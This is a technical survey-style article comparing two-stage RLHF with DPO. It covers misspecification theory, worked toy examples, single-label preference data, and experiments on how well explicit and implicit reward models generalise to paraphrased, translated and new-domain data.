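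Including the reference model again requires one more assumption. The optimal policy in the second stage is now proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp r(x, y), and a network may be unable to represent this product even if it can represent each factor. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume realisability, meaning that the policy class contains the policies that fit the pairs best among all possible policies, both with and without the reference model. With matching classes, exact optimisation and realisability, two-stage RLHF and DPO give the same result.

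This makes the success of two-stage RLHF puzzling. A reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the pairs it was trained on. Sampling new answers from the policy adds none, because the reward model labels them. So if two-stage RLHF does better than DPO, one of the assumptions must have failed.

### Four cases of misspecification

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumptions about classes but keep exact optimisation. They suppose unlimited comparisons between answers from the reference model, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and judge a policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty. The outcome depends on whether the true reward lies in the reward class and whether the optimal policy lies in the policy class:

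| True reward in reward class? | Optimal policy in policy class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy; two-stage RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | If the classes match, both give the same policy and online DPO can beat it; otherwise either can win |

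A small example shows why RLHF does better than DPO when the policy is too limited but the reward model is not. A prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the three answers are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can make the bad third answer less likely only by favouring one good answer over the other.

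Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. People choose between the two good answers at random, so those pairs pull θ towards 0. Comparisons of answer 1 with answer 3 pull θ up, and comparisons of answer 2 with answer 3 pull it down equally hard. DPO therefore stays at θ = 0 for every β, and the policy still gives the bad answer a third of the time. Two-stage RLHF learns the rewards 1, 1 and 0 and then finds the θ with the highest value. With β at 0.1, θ = 4 gives an expected reward of 0.98 and a KL penalty of 0.10, so its value is 0.88, compared with 0.67 at θ = 0. Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, is in some cases no better than plain DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss close to the RLHF objective.

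DPO does better when the restriction is on the reward model instead. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward function must score the third answer exactly halfway between the other two. The reward function that best fits the same comparisons is then constant. RLHF therefore has nothing to optimise, and its policy stays at the reference model, which has a value of 0.67. DPO does not use the reward model, so it finds the optimal policy, which has a value of 0.96.

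When both models are too weak and their classes match, the two methods fit the same reward and produce the same policy. Online DPO can do better because its pairs come from the current policy, so it fits the reward most closely on the answers that policy gives.

When one class is larger than the other, either method can produce the better policy. One example uses the one-parameter policy again, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, but the reward model can represent only one function, which scores the answers 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This function wrongly puts answer 2 below answer 3, and it predicts people's choices less well than DPO's constant implicit reward. Yet it moves the policy to θ = 1, where the value is 0.73, while DPO stays at 0.67. Shi and colleagues conclude that the gap between the methods reflects the gap in quality between their rewards. This example fits that conclusion only if quality means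 how good a policy the reward leads to, rather than how accurately it predicts choices.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too weak to represent its target. A reward model has to represent only the reward, while the optimal policy's token probabilities also depend on the reference model, through the soft values.

The researchers tested the predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and linear head. RLHF did better with the true reward and a weakened policy. Online DPO did better with a weakened reward model, whether the policy was full or weakened. With neither weakened, RLHF came to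 outperform online DPO as the researchers scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4. They had also predicted this, because online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective less closely when rewards are large. The comparisons used three random seeds and only the online variant of DPO, so they provide little evidence about plain DPO in larger models.

### Simple rewards and limited data

Swamy and colleagues found in experiments that training against an explicit reward model beat plain DPO even when both started from the same model and used the same pairs, although theory predicts equal results when the reward and policy classes match. They argue that this is because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, a scorer can learn from a few successful routes that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know which way to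 turn at every junction.

If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model can get close to the true reward with limited data. The second stage then only has to search policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF here amounts to choosing the policy in that smaller set that best fits the preference pairs. The proof requires that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and that the best policy in the smaller set itself corresponds to a simple reward. Whether the rewards behind human preferences are simple is an empirical question.

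Shi and colleagues construct a case in which they can calculate the advantage. Answers are two tokens long, and d numerical features describe each token in its context. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, but only k of the d weights for the first token are nonzero. Reward learning has to find those k weights, while DPO has to fit the soft value of each first token, which also depends on the reference model's probabilities for the second token.

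For example, suppose the reward is 1 point whenever the second token is "please", whatever the first token is. This reward is sparse, meaning that few of its weights matter, and a reward model can represent it with one weight. The optimal policy isn't sparse, because it favours first tokens that the reference model often follows with "please". DPO therefore has to learn something about every possible first token.

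With n preference pairs and known weights for the second token, the average squared error in the estimated reward differences shrinks in proportion to k log d / n for reward learning and d / n for DPO. Both classes contain the right answer, so misspecification does not contribute to the gap.

The rate k log d / n, however, applies to an estimator that limits the number of nonzero weights to k, which generally requires searching an enormous number of combinations. For an estimator that can be computed efficiently, the guarantee is only √(k log d / n). Shi and colleagues prove their lower limit on DPO's error once n reaches roughly d², and with that many pairs √(k log d / n) is larger than d / n. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the efficient estimator.

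The advantage of reward learning also looks modest at realistic model sizes. If d is 4,096, as in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, d² is about 17 million pairs. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a reward model can be effective with 4.2% to 7.5% of the features. At those ratios, k log d is between 35% and 62% of d, so reward learning would reduce the error by a factor of less than three, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The proof covers only answers of two tokens, although Shi and colleagues expect the intuition to apply to longer ones.

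Their experiment with ordinary training is easier to relate to practice. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO, using labels for overall quality or for safety. Each model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This agrees with the theory's prediction about limited data, but the experiment didn't vary sparsity, so some other difference between the explicit and implicit rewards could explain the result.

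### DPO as a projection

If a policy has too little capacity, DPO can leave it worse than it was before training. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) explain this geometrically in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The true rewards of all m prompt-answer pairs can be represented as a single point in an m-dimensional space. A policy with d parameters can express only a d-dimensional surface of implicit rewards in that space, and d is far smaller than m.

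With unlimited data, DPO finds the point on this surface that is nearest to the true reward. The distance is the KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and those that the implicit reward predicts, summed over all pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. The weights affect which point DPO finds only if the true reward is not on the surface.

Their example has the same one-parameter policy as before, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, but the rewards are now 2, 3 and 1. Answer 2 is the best, so θ ought to fall. Suppose, however, that almost all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Answer 1 is better by one point, so people choose it 73% of the time, and DPO reproduces this rate by making βθ equal to 1. With β at 2, it raises θ from 0 to 0.5:

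| θ | Probability of answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| 0 (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 (DPO) | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |

DPO has made the best answer the least likely one and lowered the expected reward below that of the untrained model. Two-stage RLHF with the true reward and the same β would set θ to about −0.33, giving an expected reward of 2.13. DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction, to about −0.21, if all three comparisons had been equally common.

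More data or a better optimiser would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum. The reference model also covers every possible answer. Earlier theory had identified broad coverage as a condition for DPO to succeed, but Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage alone is not sufficient.

Their repair, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that in RLHF, when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, many different rewards lead a limited policy to the same optimum. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of answers 1 and 2 leaves the best θ unchanged, because changing θ only trades one of these answers against the other.

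AuxDPO adds a correction to the implicit reward of each training answer and learns the corrections together with the policy. A penalty multiplies each correction by the gradient of the reference model's log-probability for that answer and pushes the average of these products towards zero. This discourages corrections that would alter RLHF's solution. In the example, the penalty forces the corrections for answers 1 and 2 to be equal. Setting θ to −0.25 and the corrections to 2.5, 2.5 and 1 then reproduces the rewards 2, 3 and 1 exactly, so it no longer matters which comparisons are most common. This θ differs slightly from RLHF's −0.33 because β is only 2.

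Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and DPOP, on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 39.3% with AuxDPO and to 27.1% with DPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO reached 52.0% and DPO 46.6%. They also measured how often each model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. On this measure, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data, but lost to IPO in one.

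These gains are large but don't prove that misspecification was the cause. AuxDPO has two extra free parameters for every training pair, which might also absorb label noise. The language-model tests didn't include two-stage RLHF, so they can't show how close AuxDPO comes to the solution it approximates in theory.

### How a chosen answer can become less probable

The one-parameter policy also helps to explain why DPO can make a chosen answer less probable. If the data is a single pair in which a person chose answer 3 over answer 2, the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards is βθ, so raising θ lowers the loss. At θ = 0.5, the probability of the rejected answer has fallen from 33% to 19%, but that of the chosen answer has also fallen, from 33% to 31%. The probability of answer 1, which was not in the pair, has risen to 51%.

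This happens because the answers share parameters. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a small gradient step on one pair would always make the chosen answer more probable. Here, a single θ controls all three answers. In a language model, different answers share nearly all their parameters, so a change that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make the chosen one less likely.

Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Gopalan and colleagues note that earlier studies explained it through individual gradient steps. The effect is worse in their example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, where the best answer becomes less probable while an inferior one becomes more probable. This occurs at the exact minimum of the loss, so a different optimiser wouldn't prevent it.

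### One label per pair

Unlimited Bradley–Terry data would show how often people prefer one answer to the other, for example 73% of the time. Many real datasets contain only one label per pair, so the observed rate is always 100%. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the policy DPO approaches is then the same for every reference model and every β. Nothing in the theory keeps the policy near its starting point. Early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) do this in practice, but neither is part of DPO's derivation, and they can obscure its connection to RLHF.

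Single labels also underlie the condition that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose. For any pair, the RLHF-optimal policy satisfies

log(π*(y⁺ | x)/π*(y⁻ | x)) = log(π_ref(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) + [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]/β

If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the right-hand side is negative, and even the optimal policy goes on favouring that answer. DPO, by contrast, keeps pushing towards the chosen answer. Yang and colleagues therefore state that the methods have equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

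log(π_ref(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) > −[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]/β

They found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. The reward term averaged 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47. Differences in length probably account for part of this spread, because longer answers are usually less probable regardless of quality.

The "only if" half of the statement is too strong when people label pairs repeatedly. Suppose the reference log-ratio is −20, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.1. The condition fails, and the optimal log-ratio under RLHF is −20 + 10 = −10. If many people label the pair, 73% of them pick y⁺, and DPO's loss is lowest when the log-ratio rises by 10, also to −10. The methods agree, as they do in the analysis of Shi and colleagues when both classes are adequate.

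The two methods disagree if DPO trains on a single label while RLHF uses the true reward, but that comparison is unequal. An unrestricted reward model trained on the same label would also widen its score gap without limit. It seems more accurate to read the condition as a check on whether RLHF's optimal policy ranks each pair as the annotator did.

A poor reference model appears to harm DPO in practice. Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from a fifth of the dataset, then trained it on the remaining pairs. They compared DPO with their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which requires the chosen answer to lead the rejected one by an extra margin. This margin is larger when the reference model assigns both answers low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to everyday requests, DPO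 won 17.2% of comparisons and CPO won 27.6%, after a correction for length. With the original reference model and a different judge, the gap was much smaller, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO.

Hu and colleagues identify a separate problem that remains even with unlimited labels. They prove, under mild assumptions about the data, that if the reference model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, DPO cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones. When the policy equals the reference model, DPO predicts a tie for every pair. For almost any real pattern of preferences, moving the policy away from the reference model can then lower the loss, however good that model was. The proof covers a broad family of losses that includes IPO.

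Hu and colleagues define an ideal policy as one that gives answers in proportion to how often people choose them. If it gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, people prefer the first to the second two-thirds of the time. Suppose the reference model already has these probabilities and β is 1. DPO's optimum squares them and rescales the results, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Two-stage RLHF with the true reward has the same optimum, so the objection applies to the objective that both methods share, which concentrates probability on the most popular answers. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the model is meant to give its best answer or to reflect the range of human opinion.

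An alternative, explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), compares the policy's own probabilities with people's choices without using an implicit reward. In a three-answer test with very weak regularisation towards the reference model, EXPO recovered the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whereas DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on the top answer.

### Real optimisers and unknown classes

Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF has an advantage over DPO when the policy is weak, but their result assumes that training finds the best policy in the class. Liu, Shi and Sun, in their survey for statisticians, describe PPO as a practical algorithm that solves the objective only approximately. A PPO run that doesn't reach the best policy could therefore do worse than DPO even in settings where the theorem applies. Gradient descent on DPO's loss isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum either.

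It is also hard to tell which of the four cases applies to a given pair of models. Nobody can list the policies that a network with billions of parameters can represent, or the ones that training will find from a particular starting point. Shi and colleagues sort published experiments into their cases after the fact. For example, they attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model, and PPO's wins elsewhere to good ones. That may be right, but these results give the scheme little support because it can explain either outcome. A proper test would need to establish the strength of each model before comparing the policies.

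Most of these proofs also assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single true reward. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't reasonable for data pooled from many annotators, who may want different things. The proofs that one method can do worse than the other mostly rely on examples with two or three possible answers. They establish that a gap can exist, but only experiments can measure its size in a working language model.

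## Experiments on how well each method judges answers

The simplest way to compare explicit and implicit reward models as judges is to train both on the same preference pairs and measure their ranking accuracy on new ones.

### Familiar and shifted data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made an early systematic comparison of explicit and implicit reward models. They built both kinds from three chat models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, and trained each reward model on one of three datasets. People compared chatbots' answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, while GPT-4 compared them in UltraFeedback. They tested every reward model on unseen pairs of answers from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets, which differed in their prompts, the source of their answers and often the judge.

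| Base model | Training data | Own dataset: explicit | Own dataset: implicit | Other datasets: explicit | Other datasets: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3% | 74.6% | 62.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1% | 81.2% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
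| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5% | 79.9% | 69.0% | 67.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6% | 81.7% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

On familiar data, the explicit and implicit models did equally well, averaging 76.6% and 76.7%. On the other datasets they averaged 66.3% and 63.5%, and the explicit model was ahead in all nine rows. Across all their tests with shifted data, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit model scored 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The change of dataset mattered more than the kind of reward model, since it lowered even the explicit models' average by about 10 points.

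The implicit model's deficit also varied with the type of shift. After training on HH-RLHF, the implicit Gemma-2B model correctly ranked 64.0% of pairs from Nectar, a collection of chat prompts with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 68.9% for the explicit model. After training on Arena, which is closer to Nectar, the implicit model scored a point higher than the explicit one.

To separate the causes, Lin and colleagues changed one thing at a time. In one experiment they trained Gemma-2B on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. In another they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its answers with new ones from two versions of Llama-3-8B. The explicit model did better in both experiments.

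Poor tuning of the implicit models probably doesn't explain these results. The researchers chose the training settings for each kind of model based on its accuracy on unseen UltraFeedback pairs, and they trained the implicit models for two passes through the data and the explicit models for one.

### Changes of wording and changes of subject

Razin and colleagues distinguish two of the ways a new dataset can differ from the training data. In a token-level shift, the answers mean much the same as those in training but use different words. In a domain shift, the subject changes, for example from general chat to mathematics.

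Both kinds of reward model were trained from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models learned from 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another from 1,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions in RewardMATH, a collection of maths problems. After training, both kinds ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so any later difference between them comes from how well they generalise.

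Each test set had 200 pairs. GPT-4.1 produced three of the sets from the UltraFeedback test answers, one by paraphrasing them with as little shared wording as possible and the other two by translating them into French and Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. The table gives the average accuracy of explicit and implicit reward models, and the share of 18 runs (six models with three random seeds each) that each type won. A difference of less than one point counts as a tie. The explicit model's figure comes first in each cell.

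| Test pairs | Accuracy after chat training | Runs won | Accuracy after maths training | Runs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% / 64.6% | 100% / 0% | 48.7% / 47.5% | 39% / 50% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% / 57.9% | 100% / 0% | 46.7% / 43.3% | 56% / 28% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% / 61.6% | 72% / 11% | 48.4% / 47.5% | 39% / 39% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% / 61.2% | 89% / 0% | 48.5% / 46.2% | 56% / 22% |
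| RewardMATH | 59.4% / 59.3% | 39% / 39% | 97.1% / 97.2% | 17% / 17% |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% / 73.7% | 22% / 78% | 98.8% / 51.5% | 100% / 0% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% / 83.0% | 0% / 72% | 60.4% / 74.0% | 11% / 89% |

The clearest case of a token-level shift is in the maths-trained models. Explicit and implicit models were both almost perfect on new RewardMATH pairs. On the maths pairs from RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the explicit models stayed at 99% accuracy while the implicit ones fell to about the level of guessing.

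The chat results are harder to interpret. The explicit models were well ahead on paraphrased answers, but they had been equally far ahead on the original ones, and paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of each kind by 6 to 7 points. Translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more, but the implicit models had less room to fall because they started closer to 50%. Razin and colleagues regard even the original test answers as a mild token-level shift, since they resemble the training answers in meaning but not in wording. On that view, most of the implicit models' loss of accuracy from token-level shift had already occurred on the original answers.

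Under domain shift, the implicit models matched or beat the explicit ones. After chat training, they averaged 72.0% on the maths and code tests, compared with 62.1% for the explicit models. Both halves of the table use the same 200 RewardBench maths pairs, yet the order of the two kinds reverses completely with the training data, so it makes little sense to ask which kind is better at judging maths in general. The maths-trained models ranked fewer than half of the chat pairs correctly, so a higher score among them on chat doesn't mean much.

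### Why two studies of the same dataset disagree

Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback and found a gap of less than 3 points on familiar data, where Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10. The two studies also disagree about maths and code. Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B models on RewardBench, whose reasoning category consists of maths and code:

| Training data | Average over all categories: explicit | Average: implicit | Reasoning: explicit | Reasoning: implicit |
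|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 56.3% | 60.1% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 68.5% | 61.6% | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 69.4% | 63.8% | 83.0% | 71.7% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 11 points higher on reasoning than the implicit one, whereas Razin and colleagues found the reverse with the same training source. Only the Arena-trained models fit the pattern in which the implicit model does better in a new domain. Lin and colleagues call that result surprising and say that reasoning on unfamiliar data needs further study.

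The amount of training data is the most likely explanation. Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback samples, fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues, and made one or two passes through them instead of five. The explicit models scored much better on reasoning in the larger study, while the implicit models scored no higher. Shi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2-large also supports this explanation for familiar data, because the explicit model's lead grew as the number of pairs shrank. But no one has varied the size of the training set while testing for both kinds of shift, and Lin and colleagues also used different base models from Razin and colleagues.

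It is also unclear whether the gap closes in larger models. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues tested models with more than 8 billion parameters. In Nikulkov's tests, the explicit model's lead on complete answers grew with model size, but the explicit and implicit models were trained with different settings.

### Why an implicit score depends on wording

Razin and colleagues explain the sensitivity to wording by working out how one training step changes the score of an answer outside the training data. To keep the mathematics simple, they hold the hidden states fixed, so training changes only the last layer, which is the vector u in an explicit reward model and the output matrix in an implicit one.

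For the explicit model, a gradient step on one preference pair adds a multiple of h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) to u. The reward is the product of u and the hidden state, so the score of a new answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, the angle brackets denote an inner product, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The new answer's score rises if its hidden state is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected answer's. The answer's words affect this change only through the hidden state. Since hidden states encode a good deal of meaning, training on "yes" can raise the score of "certainly".

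The implicit model's output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's probability depends on the product of its row and the hidden state just before it. If answers are one token long, a training step changes only two rows. It moves the chosen token's row towards the prompt's hidden state and the rejected token's row away from it.

Suppose the model can answer a question in four ways and an annotator has preferred "yes" to "no". A small step adds 0.1 to the output for "yes" and subtracts 0.1 from the output for "no", before the model converts the outputs to probabilities:

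| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.400 | 0.432 | +0.077 |
| certainly | 0.300 | 0.293 | −0.023 |
| no | 0.200 | 0.177 | −0.123 |
| nope | 0.100 | 0.098 | −0.023 |

The log-probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" have fallen by the same amount, because the extra probability for "yes" came from the other tokens. The two words still have equal implicit rewards, so the model has learned nothing about which of them is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed hidden states, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of tokens that were not in the training data stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The explicit model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the best dividing line between the chosen and rejected hidden states also separates that pair correctly.

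With longer answers, the change in the implicit score is a sum over every combination of a token in the new answer and a token in the training pair. When the training token comes from the chosen answer, the combination adds to the new answer's score if the two tokens are the same and their contexts are similar. If the tokens differ, it can lower the score, most likely when each token would be a natural choice in the other's place, as with synonyms. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of it.

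Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen training answers expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". They trained four small language models on these answers, this time updating all the parameters. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. With paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

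An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, perhaps partly because of how the paraphrases were worded. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as did half of the rejected training answers. A model that had learned to penalise this opening would rank the new pairs backwards. It would still be relying on surface wording, as the theory predicts, but other paraphrases might produce an accuracy closer to 50%.

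Razin and colleagues checked whether the gap arose instead because the implicit score uses every token's hidden state or because it uses a reference model. They trained an explicit model on the average of all the hidden states and an implicit model without a reference model, but neither change removed the gap.

The experiments also included a generative reward model, which asks the language model whether an answer is correct and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After chat training it scored 71.4% on familiar pairs and 66.6% on paraphrases and translations, much closer to the explicit models' scores than to the implicit models'. This model keeps the output matrix but always uses the probability of the same token. This suggests that the implicit models' weakness comes from scoring an answer through the probabilities of its own words.

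The theory doesn't explain why the implicit models did better in some new domains, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. They also found that explicit models separate the two answers in a pair by a wider margin, relative to the overall spread of their scores. Accuracy doesn't measure this margin, but the margin matters for training because earlier proofs showed that a reward with little variation gives reinforcement learning a weak signal.

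### Judging without being able to generate

Another explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model is harder to train. The same network also generates answers, so it might have to learn to produce good ones before it could recognise them.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can recognise good answers without being able to generate them reliably. It can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one even if training multiplies the total probability of correct answers by no more than exp(δ/β). Suppose the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and training multiplies the probability of each correct answer by about 2.7 without changing the relative probabilities of wrong answers. Every correct answer then has a log-ratio 1 higher than every wrong one. The implicit reward model therefore ranks all pairs of right and wrong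 answers perfectly, but the trained model still generates a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion attempts.

They tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know of no efficient way to find one in every network. Each prompt listed the points and links of a network, usually with ten points. The chosen answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer listed all the points in an order that required a missing link. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000 such pairs:

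| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes generated | cannot generate | 0 |

The implicit model judged routes slightly better than the explicit one, but it wrote no correct routes for any network in the training or test set. Other network sizes, learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

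This disproves the claim that an implicit model must become a good generator to be a good judge. It provides less evidence about tasks where quality depends on the answer as a whole. All the answers here contained every point once, so the model only had to check whether each point had a link to the next. A score summed over tokens suits this kind of check unusually well.

### Whole-answer and token-wise scores

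Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to separate the effect of summing over tokens from that of subtracting the reference model's log-probability. The scorers were an ordinary explicit reward model, a token-wise model that used only β log π(y | x), and a DPO model that used the full log-ratio. All three started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained for one pass on the same 92,900 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

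On unseen comparisons, the explicit model predicted best, followed by the token-wise model and then the DPO model. Both changes therefore made the scorer worse, even on familiar data. Razin and colleagues also found that removing the reference model didn't close the gap with the explicit model, but they saw no clear benefit from doing so.

Swamy and colleagues measured how much probability each scorer gave to people's choices. A scorer that ranks every pair correctly can still do badly on this measure if the gaps between its scores are too small. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. The researchers sampled summaries from the fine-tuned model and from a DPO model, selected the summary each scorer rated highest, and had GPT-4o judge the results on 600 posts. As N grew, the three scorers ended up in the same order as before.

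Using a DPO model's implicit reward to select among that model's own summaries still improved quality, so a model can contain information about quality that ordinary sampling doesn't fully use. But the separately trained explicit model was significantly better at picking out good summaries from the same samples. Explicit models much smaller than the summarising model did about as well as models of equal size, and much larger ones brought no visible gain.

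The training settings may have favoured the explicit model. Its learning rate was ten times that of the other two scorers. The researchers had chosen the lower rate because it made DPO models write better summaries, but it may not be the best rate for judging. Lin and colleagues tuned both kinds of model for judging and found no average difference between them on familiar data.

Swamy and colleagues suspect that token-wise scores are harder to learn because a value function is often more complex than the reward. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment doesn't rule this out, because a value function can be hard to learn from limited data even if a model can learn it without being able to generate correct answers.

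### Published models on newer benchmarks

Controlled experiments use models, usually small ones, that researchers trained for the purpose. Benchmarks of published models cover what developers release but lack that control.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks they had language models write four answers in different styles. They then had them write four prompts, each of which made a different answer the best fit. One task was about the meaning of armed robbery. A short formal definition fits a prompt from someone who is drafting legal documents, while a long casual explanation fits one from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of every prompt brought the total to 13,164. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including two DPO models with their matching reference models.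 The table compares five of them:

| Model | Kind | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

The Tulu 3 DPO model was nearly 15 points behind the best explicit model, Skywork's, on pairs, but the two differ in more than the kind of score they produce. The Skywork model started from Qwen3 and the DPO model from Llama 3.1, and their developers trained them on different preference data. Skywork built its model to score answers, while the Tulu 3 DPO model is a chatbot whose score is a by-product. Any of these differences could have affected the result. The eight explicit models in the benchmark range from 50%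 to 70%, so the choice of base model, data and training method evidently makes a large difference even when the kind of score stays the same.

The two Tulu 3 models make a closer comparison because both started from Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between them is half as large, at 7 points. Zhou and Li used both models as their developers had released them and didn't match the training pairs or settings, so this isn't a controlled experiment either.

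Length may also put the implicit scores at a disadvantage here. The most verbose answers in the benchmark average about 1,100 tokens and the least verbose about 530. The implicit score is a log-ratio summed over tokens, so doubling the number of tokens can change it a great deal for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

The DPO models did well on one measure. Zhou and Li checked whether a model ranked the four answers identically for all three phrasings of a prompt. The DPO models did so 58.8% and 55.9% of the time, and the best Skywork model 58.0%. This is compatible with the finding that implicit models are sensitive to wording, because this test changed the wording of the prompt, not the answers. A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the answers identically every time.

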